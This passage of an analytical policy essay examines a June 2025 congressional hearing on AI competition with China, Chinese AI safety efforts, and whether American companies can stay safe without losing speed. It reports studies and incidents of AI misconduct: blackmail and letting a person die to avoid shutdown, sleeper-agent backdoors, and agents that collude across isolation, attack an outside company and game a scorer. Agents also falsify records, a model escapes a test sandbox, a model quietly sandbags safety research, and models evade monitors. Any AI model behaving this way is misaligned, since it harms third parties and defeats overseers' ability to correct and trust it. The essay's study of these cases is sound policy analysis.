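That comment suggests how to judge whether the frame helped. If it led members to understand the danger, some who spoke at the June 2025 hearing should later have supported rules that bind American companies. Such a rule might make a developer test its models for loss of control, let outsiders check the results, or delay a release. Bills to track chips or ban Chinese models don't count, because a member who cared only about China would support those too. Sponsoring a bill is a better sign than voting for one, since party leaders decide which bills come to a vote. The sign is stronger still if the sponsor is a Republican or if the AI companies object.

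The test is a little unfair to members who were persuaded but had other priorities, and a member who passes it may have been persuaded by something other than the hearing, such as a later accident. It would still separate concern about uncontrolled AI from concern about Chinese AI, which the hearing could not do. The first signs were not encouraging. The committee called a later hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", according to *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) listed proposals to oversee frontier AI, and none of the four sponsors it named had questioned the witnesses in June 2025.

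## Was China racing to superintelligence without regard to safety?

Much of the argument for racing depends on what China is doing, and speakers at the hearing made sweeping claims about that. Krishnamoorthi said China was making an "all-out push to dominate AGI". Mahnken suspected that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". Clark said DeepSeek tested its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and did no safety work beyond that.

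Together, these claims describe a country that wants the most powerful AI possible, may build it first and would not care if it was dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a country can want superintelligence but be unable to build it, or be careless about safety while mainly wanting AI for manufacturing and censorship.

The hearing produced little evidence on this question. In the committee's transcript, Krishnamoorthi gave no source for the claim that China was making an all-out push. Beall recalled noticing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during his 2018 New Year speech. He took this as a sign that China's leaders were serious about AI, which is surely right but isn't evidence about their plans for AGI. On safety, only Clark presented systematic measurements. Krishnamoorthi cited a test in which his staff asked Claude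 and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting eating disorders, which Claude refused to write and DeepSeek wrote.

### What Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek measured

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and an updated version in late May. Anthropic tested both for abilities that matter to national security, using some of the tests it runs on its own models. In an addendum to his written testimony, Clark reported that each version was about six months behind the best American models when it came out.

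| Test | Original R1 | Updated R1 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of another AI model (median) | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (October 2024), 200% (May 2025) |
| Tasks related to pandemic pathogens (out of 100) | About 17 | About 22 | About 50 (February 2025), over 80 (May 2025) |
| Refusals of 24 questions about biological weapons | Not given | 4 | 13 and 12 (May 2025) |

Six months is a rough summary of very uneven results. The updated R1 was much worse at speeding up another model's training than a Claude model seven months older. This was the test closest to automated AI research, so DeepSeek was furthest behind in one of the abilities that matter most to a race to superintelligence. It did better on other tests, and its R1 models beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons.

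The 24 questions in the last row were at expert level, and specialists had rated them as concerning. If the updated R1 and Claude were equally likely to refuse, a gap as wide as 4 against 12 would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred, so the difference is probably real. But one Claude model also failed to refuse 11 of the questions, and the other failed to refuse 12. Stevens later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark repeated the figures in his reply without pointing out that they contradicted her claim.

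Refusal rates measure how willing a model is to help, not how much help it can give. In September, Clark told Stevens that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". Members had not heard this in June, and it makes the refusal figures much less alarming. The figures were reason to worry about what might happen if DeepSeek's models became more capable and its safeguards stayed the same.

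The tests were also limited because they covered one Chinese company and a competitor ran them. Anthropic kept the questions secret to prevent gaming, and Clark noted that some public tests had made the updated R1 look closer to the frontier than it was. But this meant outsiders could not check his results.

Clark had good evidence for the charge about party doctrine. Anthropic asked the updated R1 to moderate online content, with very little instruction on what to remove. Its decisions consistently matched known Chinese restrictions. Both versions of R1 also gave harsher ratings to posts criticizing human rights abuses by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States.

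Clark's claim that DeepSeek did nothing else went too far. The updated R1 did refuse four questions, though it may have learned to do so from American models' outputs. His written statement was more careful, calling doctrine "the main area" in which Anthropic saw signs of intervention. In September he wrote that DeepSeek had not disclosed what testing it did, if any. That is a fair complaint, but a company may run tests without publishing them. A week later, DeepSeek published some test results in a peer-reviewed Nature paper on R1. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from 2024.

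### Does China want superintelligence?

Since 2017 the Chinese government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal Tokuda mentioned at the hearing. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest decision-making bodies, called in a single sentence for attention to developing AGI and to preventing risks. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task.

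China's more detailed plans are mostly about using AI. Two months after the hearing, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan. The plan set targets for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but no target date for AGI. These are the targets of a government that wants AI throughout its economy, and China could meet them without anything close to superintelligence, although a government can pursue both widespread use and AGI.

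Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a stage on the way to superintelligence. These aims sound much like those of American AI companies. Krishnamoorthi's claim was therefore fair about some companies but unproven about the Chinese state. The USCC in Washington had made the clearest official call for a race to AGI when it proposed a new Manhattan Project.

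China could have a secret programme that its public plans don't mention, so it would be more useful to know where its scarce chips go. A government racing to superintelligence would probably concentrate them on a few enormous training runs and automated research, even if that left other companies with too few to serve their customers, while one following the AI Plus plan would spread them more widely. American intelligence agencies might be able to tell which was happening. Clark told Moran that the agencies urgently needed resources to find out how advanced Chinese systems were and whether they could do AI research, so he evidently doubted that the US government already knew.

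### Could China get there first?

Estimates of China's lag depend heavily on what people measure. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the same House committee in April 2026 that China was about seven months behind. He took the figure from the research group Epoch AI, which had found that average lag since 2023. Clark had written that R1 temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. An 18-month lead before R1 is hard to reconcile with Epoch's average, so Clark and Epoch were probably measuring different abilities.

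In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which seemed to show China catching up. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. The Decoder (2026) reported that K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular tests but was far behind them in mathematics and cybersecurity. CAISI and its British counterpart had tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

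Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI diverged further that autumn. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

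Both could be right, because when leading models all score near the top of a test, a difference of a few points can represent many months of work. The gap also varies from one ability to another. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 percent on a test of AI coding agents, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. On that test alone, China would seem to have caught up. None of these tests covers the models that companies keep for their own research, which would probably decide a race to superintelligence.

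Mahmood thought distillation might explain why the lag had stayed so steady. Anthropic had reported that Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. One company, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million of them. Mahmood argued that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because Chinese developers also learn from published research and get similar chips somewhat later, which could keep the lag steady too. He admitted it was hard to estimate how much distillation had helped.

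If Mahmood is right, China is less likely to reach superintelligence first, because its progress depends on work Americans have already done. Chips also hold Chinese companies back. Clark wrote that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as American developers to get the same result, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

The crackdown on distillation should provide better evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind when American companies block the copying, their progress depended on it. If they keep up, Mahnken's description of China as a fast follower is out of date. The most worrying result would be a Chinese model that beat the best American ones on private tests, especially tests of AI research. Clark wrote that any model that outscored American ones on Anthropic's private tests would deserve attention as a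 matter of national security. In CAISI's tests, K3 scored far below the best American models.

### Was anyone in China talking about the risks?

Mahnken's suspicion was wrong. In September 2024, TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published a safety framework that covered the danger of AI copying itself, acquiring resources and trying to take control from humans. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could be a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect. He also warned against "disorderly competition", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. In April, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

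In February 2025 Chinese researchers and officials also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. In a paper published in June, the month of the hearing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI". In July Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the organizers released a plan for global AI governance, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported.

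Mahnken's claim would have been better supported if he had said that this talk had produced few binding rules. TC260 published a second version of its framework in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might preview future standards and regulations but noted that nobody had to follow it. Geopolitechs was more sceptical, judging in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that China's lively academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law, it added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

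Officials also had other priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a major state-affiliated think tank. CAICT accepted that people might lose control of AGI but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Mahnken probably would not have ranked the risk higher than CAICT did.

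The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security, and officials use it for political censorship as well as for dangerous AI abilities. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a government security assessment, much of it about political content, before offering many AI chatbots to the Chinese public. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cited research showing that the country's technical standards for AI increasingly included political requirements. China therefore had compulsory tests before release, largely of what a model might say about the Communist Party, while tests in the United States were voluntary and largely covered weapons and cyberattacks. At the time of the hearing, neither country required developers to test whether people could keep control of their models.

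By 2026 AI safety had become more prominent in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety and that a state-backed testing institution had added the dangers of frontier AI to its benchmark. In July, Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time. In September, Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology, and that TC260 had released a third version of its framework.

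Visitors to that conference came away less encouraged. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities still focused mainly on controlling information, not on catastrophic misuse or AI escaping human control. DigiChina's *Forum* collected specialists' responses to Xi's speech at the conference. Discussing reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, one contributor could not tell whether officials were worried about AI's behaviour or about losing technology to foreigners.

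### What Chinese companies did about safety

The companies' record is mixed. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. So Clark was too sweeping when he wrote in September that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to "the basics of responsible model development". But DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article also noted that none of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy.

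The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did more. In July 2025 it published a plan for managing severe risks and the results of its own tests of frontier models. It worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety. Concordia also publishes much of what English speakers read about AI safety in China, so it is describing a movement it belongs to, though its newsletters include plenty of bad news. Chinese researchers have also published work on how often AI agents copy themselves and on making AI for protein design safer.

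Most Chinese AI companies seem to do little more on safety than the government requires. Asia Society's visitors found that Chinese labs generally treated safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Several people told the visitors that American chip controls made this worse by leaving labs with too little computing power for testing. People who want the controls lifted have a reason to say this, but it may still be true, since a company short of chips will be tempted to use them for training instead.

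The government's tests don't fill the gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* described CAICT inviting companies to register for its assessments, so a company with something to hide could choose not to take part. When CAICT tested coding models, it found most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting offensive operations when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it.

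Some signs of change appeared in the autumn of 2026. Wagner and Lindblad reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department and that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had come out in stages. But in May, Concordia had reported from its monitoring that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

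Moonshot made the most concrete safety decision by a Chinese developer that autumn. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data and practice tasks but kept what the model needed for ordinary programming. It did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

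| Model | Score on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and kept it below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. So Moonshot did roughly what it said it would do. It deliberately gave up some performance and published figures showing how much. But the released model was still far better at hacking than K3, and an attacker who wanted a better one could download DeepSeek's.

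Removing the material makes more sense for an open model than training it to refuse. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the weights. Further training could also restore the missing skills, but that takes data and expertise. Moonshot may have acted partly to please regulators. The week before, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for creating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

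Moonshot's decision contradicts the claim that Chinese developers care only about party doctrine, but it concerned misuse. Constantin reported that in August K3 had escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The escape is a small example of what Clark called accident risk. Removing lessons on hacking would do little to reduce a model's tendency to break the rules of a test.

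A Chinese company that delayed a profitable model because it had resisted correction in a test would be giving good evidence that it took that danger seriously. Releasing the model anyway would be good evidence of neglect. Outsiders could know which a company had done only if companies published the results of such tests before release or let independent testers in, and the same is true of American companies. Governments are poorly placed to do this testing themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that no single American institution was clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models, and that China, where authority is also divided among many agencies, had a similar problem.

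## Can American companies manage the danger without losing speed?

If China was less careless than Mahnken suspected and still months behind, the United States perhaps had room for some caution. Dusty Johnson told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values", and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances of winning.

Clark compared AI with cars. He said people buy cars because airbags and seat belts will protect them, and that carmakers had enlarged their market by inventing them. He said American AI companies could do the same, and that a reputation for reliability would help them compete with China. "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here," he said.

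Johnson wanted to believe Clark but pointed out that resources were scarce. He then asked Mahnken whether prioritizing safety "to too great a degree" could slow the country down. "Absolutely. Absolutely," said Mahnken. Johnson had asked the two men different questions, so their answers don't necessarily conflict. Mahnken could agree that too much emphasis on safety would slow the country down without saying how much was too much. Fox Business quoted Johnson's question to Clark, followed it with Mahnken's reply to the later question, and left out what Clark had said about cars.

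### Seat belts and airbags

The history of car safety only partly supports Clark. Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards in the 1950s, and many people in the industry concluded that safety did not sell cars. Federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968. Carmakers fought a rule on airbags and automatic belts for years, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1983. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. By then manufacturers were advertising safety and buyers were paying for it, so Clark was right that it can enlarge a market. But much of the improvement came from regulation, and Clark told Khanna later that morning that it was too early for mandatory checks on AI.

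Seat belts protect the people who pay for them, but if an AI system attacks another company or escapes its developer, many of the victims will not be customers. They cannot reward a more careful developer by buying from it. Some AI safety work also happens before there is a product, while a company is training a model or testing it internally. Customers never see this work and have little reason to pay extra for it.

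### What the experiments found

Members' worries about control came largely from Anthropic's own research. The company described the blackmail test that troubled Dunn in a report released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values and was more capable, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs. Clark told the committee that it did so "in some scenarios", which was true but did not indicate how often.

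The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When they gave it more choices, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

Krishnamoorthi's question about "Alex" and "Kyle" came from a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic had published less than a week before the hearing. Its researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI that managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down. The researchers varied whether the company meant to replace Alex and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had given it. In some versions, fittingly for this committee, the goal was to serve American interests. When Alex faced both a conflict and replacement, leading models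 resorted to blackmail in 65 to 96 percent of runs, as VentureBeat reported. Five of the results were:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Clark said the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. The only Chinese model in the table attempted blackmail less often than Anthropic's best model. One scenario is not enough to rank the models, but this result does not support the idea that American companies had the problem under better control.

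OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did much better. They misunderstood the original scenario, but in a version adapted for them they attempted blackmail in only 9 percent and 1 percent of runs, respectively. High rates were therefore not inevitable in models of that generation, although the study could not establish why these two behaved differently.

In another scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen. The building's systems automatically called for help, but Alex could cancel the call. Krishnamoorthi said that Alex chose to "essentially, kill the human", which is a fair description of cancelling it. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs. The researchers described the setup as very contrived.

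Dunn's question about a "sleeper mode" referred to a different kind of experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to misbehave. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training, which in some cases taught the model to hide it better. The study shows that a model can pass its safety tests after training and still have the fault that the training was supposed to remove, though it does not show that such behaviour develops by itself.

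### Were the tests too contrived?

Clark called the blackmail test an "extreme experimental situation", and there are good reasons to be careful with it. The researchers presented a model with an affair, a threat and an email account, and removed most of its honest options. The model had been trained on a lot of fiction, in which a secret revealed early usually matters later. A model that continued the story in the obvious direction might behave quite differently in an office, where most emails are routine. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They thought both fields relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human motives.

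When researchers in the cross-company study removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, the models almost never resorted to blackmail, so the affair and the email account were not enough to produce it. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it thought were tests. This isn't conclusive, because the model sorted the runs itself and may have behaved differently in the two groups for some other reason. But it suggests that tests could make a model look safer than it is.

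Clark could also have used his car comparison to explain the blackmail test. Engineers drive cars into concrete walls, which is also an extreme experimental situation, to learn what happens in the rare crash. The blackmail test could not show members how often an AI assistant would act against its employer, just as a crash test does not measure how often people crash. Members needed evidence from real use to judge that, and there was very little in June 2025.

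### The break-in of July 2026

Thirteen months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. The test measured how well several OpenAI models, including one the company had not released, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate.

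METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check the agents were trying to get past.

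In July, hundreds of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had tasks that nobody could complete, because the test had faults its designers had not intended. Critics of the blackmail experiment had complained that researchers removed the model's honest options, but in July those options were missing by accident, as sometimes happens at work.

The agents' motives were different, however. They were trying to get a passing score, and METR did not find that they were trying to avoid replacement. Some even risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Anyone who had prepared only for an AI that fights for its own survival, as in the blackmail test, would have been looking for the wrong motive.

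Clark's claim that "we can manage this at home" looks much weaker after July. The agents worked together for days and harmed a company unconnected to the test. METR's investigators did not know why so many of the agents stopped early on 12 July. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

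Clark had also told Dunn that Americans would know about such behaviour if it occurred in American models. This prediction proved more accurate. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand full transcripts and let them return to its offices twice when they needed more data. The investigators also found behaviour that OpenAI probably would not have chosen to publicise.

But the investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days on the premises and had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR said that the report noted any important removals. METR also wrote that harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected how it worded some of the report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent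 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised readers the main takeaways and what OpenAI "still hasn't disclosed". Americans learned as much as they did because OpenAI chose to let investigators in. None of the bills introduced since has become law, so another company could refuse.

### Worse work on safety

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, a less dramatic problem that may be harder to manage. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On comparable coding tasks, it completed less when OpenAI presented the work as safety research rather than as research on making models more capable. An earlier model showed almost no difference.

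The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. Someone might reasonably object to teaching a model how to evade monitors, for example. But if the model hides its objection, a researcher who gets a poor result may conclude that the idea was bad and abandon it. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause.

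This matters for Clark's claim because AI companies increasingly rely on their models to do research. If a model works well on capabilities but less well on safety, and nobody notices, safety will fall behind even at a company that wants to advance both at the same rate.

In its September safety overview, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. But it found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. OpenAI therefore had less assurance that it would notice when Astra did break a restriction.

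### What OpenAI's caution cost

Johnson's question was hard to answer in June 2025 because no leading American company had stopped training a model for safety reasons in a way outsiders could measure. OpenAI did so twice in late summer 2026.

OpenAI had begun slowing down before the first pause. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had "critical" cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it would develop the model more slowly until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

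On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to TechSpot, the pause covered its latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company also suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet, and let some of it resume under tighter controls. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said the new safeguards had "required substantial engineering work" and that it had "incurred great cost" (Fortune, 2026).

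OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month it paused again, this time stopping the training of its most advanced models until 1 October, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

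GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against Clark's claim that there was no trade-off. OpenAI finished the model but held it back because its greater persistence, which would have helped sell it, also made it less safe. Customers want persistence in an agent that works alone for hours, but it also makes the agent look for a way around a restriction when the permitted way fails.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the shift towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In November, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

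Anthropic still made a version of Clark's argument. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. If that is right, early safety work takes less time than a later emergency stop, and OpenAI lost time because it had done too little. Outsiders have no good way to check this, since a company that has had no public incident may have been careful or lucky. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in September for companies to increase capabilities more slowly, which would have been unnecessary if safety did not slow them down.

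### Safety that sells and safety that delays

Clark was thinking of safety work that makes a product better, and there is plenty of it. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. A company that lets an agent update its customer records will pay for that improvement, so OpenAI could pursue it for purely commercial reasons.

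Pausing a training run, isolating test machines from one another, or spending a month searching a single model for hidden behaviour gives the customer nothing new. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Such documentation can protect people only if the company is prepared to stop when it cannot write a convincing safety case.

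Companies still need to do some safety work that delays releases, even if other safety work helps them sell their products. OpenAI designed its new test with a known incident in mind, and a perfect score on it does not show that a model will behave when something unfamiliar goes wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short only weeks after its predecessor had done so well on that test. The sleeper-agent study gives a more general reason for caution, because training can remove the behaviour that testers see and leave the rest. A company therefore has to spend time looking for faults that no customer has complained about. The market Clark described also could not have punished OpenAI for poor containment before the Hugging Face agents did their damage, because they did it during an internal test.

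OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and some work continued throughout. Epoch AI had estimated that China lagged the United States by about seven months on average. Even if both pauses had delayed the whole American industry, they would have reduced that lead by only about an eighth. OpenAI itself probably lost more than the length of the pauses suggests, because engineers were building safeguards instead of models and the company had to give up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It still had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by mid-November.

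The country probably lost less than this, because other American companies kept working. Beall quoted a military saying to LaHood: "slow is smooth and smooth is fast." The evidence from 2026 suggests that America could pause several times for this long and remain ahead. It is less clear that it could remain ahead after a year-long pause, which a very serious fault might require.

OpenAI had more to fear from its American rivals than from China. The title of Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, summed up its position. By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argued for continuing to build AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According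 to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

The argument is sound, though a company that wanted to slow its competitors would say much the same. It also explains why Clark and Johnson could both be partly right. The safety work of 2026 was a small burden for the United States as a whole, but it was large enough for the company that did the work that it wanted a rule binding everyone else.

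### Did powerful AI arrive on time?

All of this was more urgent if Clark was right about how soon powerful AI would come, but his forecasts varied enough that a listener could have taken away a date anywhere between 2026 and the early 2030s. In his opening statement, he said he believed that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. He made a stronger claim to LaHood, saying that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology to arrive" at the end of 2026. He was vaguer with Moulton, saying "single-digit years". When Tokuda asked who should pay for the infrastructure, he said a country of geniuses in a datacenter might exist "in several years", and spoke of a conversation about its effects in three or four years.

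Clark did not define powerful AI precisely at the hearing, but Anthropic had defined it in its March 2025 AI policy recommendations to the White House, which gave the same dates. The definition listed four abilities against which the forecast can be checked.

| What Anthropic expected powerful AI to do | How things stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | Achieved in mathematics and theoretical computer science, not yet shown in biology |
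| Use all the interfaces available to a person doing digital work | Largely achieved |
| Reason through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks | Achieved for hours and often for days, with people still steering much of the longer work |
| Control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Demonstrated in some laboratories |

The first ability was the most demanding, and in mathematics the models went beyond it. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In November, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Either proof would make a person one of the most celebrated mathematicians alive. No AI system had done anything as clearly remarkable in biology, where results depend on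 experiments that take months or years, however clever the idea.

Progress on the second and third abilities was also quick. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra could fill in online forms, update customer records, do research on the web and test a website. During the summer, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. But people still normally supervised AI's work. Google reported in October that about 88 percent of its code changes needed a person to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code.

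OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a larger claim when the company released GPT-6 Astra. He declared that the AGI era had begun, The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported. He was promoting a product, but there was also independent evidence, since the model had matched people on ARC-AGI-3, a test run by an outside organization.

Clark's forecast was largely accurate. By December 2026, within the period he had named, companies could build systems that met most of Anthropic's definition, and the leading developers had more capable models that they had not released. His stronger claim to LaHood is harder to judge, because AI had transformed mathematics and programming but not yet most of the economy.

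In its definition, Anthropic said that powerful AI would work alone for long periods while "seeking clarification and feedback when needed, much like a highly capable employee would". The part about seeking feedback was too hopeful. Many of the agents that OpenAI tested in July had impossible tasks, and they asked each other for help when a good employee would have gone to the manager.

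## What Congress did after the hearing

### The moratorium on state AI laws

At the time of the hearing, Congress was still considering a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. LaHood said the debate set innovation and competition with the CCP against consumer protection and safety. He asked each witness about the moratorium, and none endorsed it. Mahnken, who had warned against slowing down, said he would want to know more details. Beall called it "a really tough question". He said America would undoubtedly slow down against China if companies faced 5,000 pieces of state legislation, but that polls showed the public was worried and wanted federal guardrails. He would have liked a federal law that set guardrails and overrode state laws. Clark also wanted a federal framework. He said that without one, an accident or a case of misuse could bring "really, really extreme overregulation".

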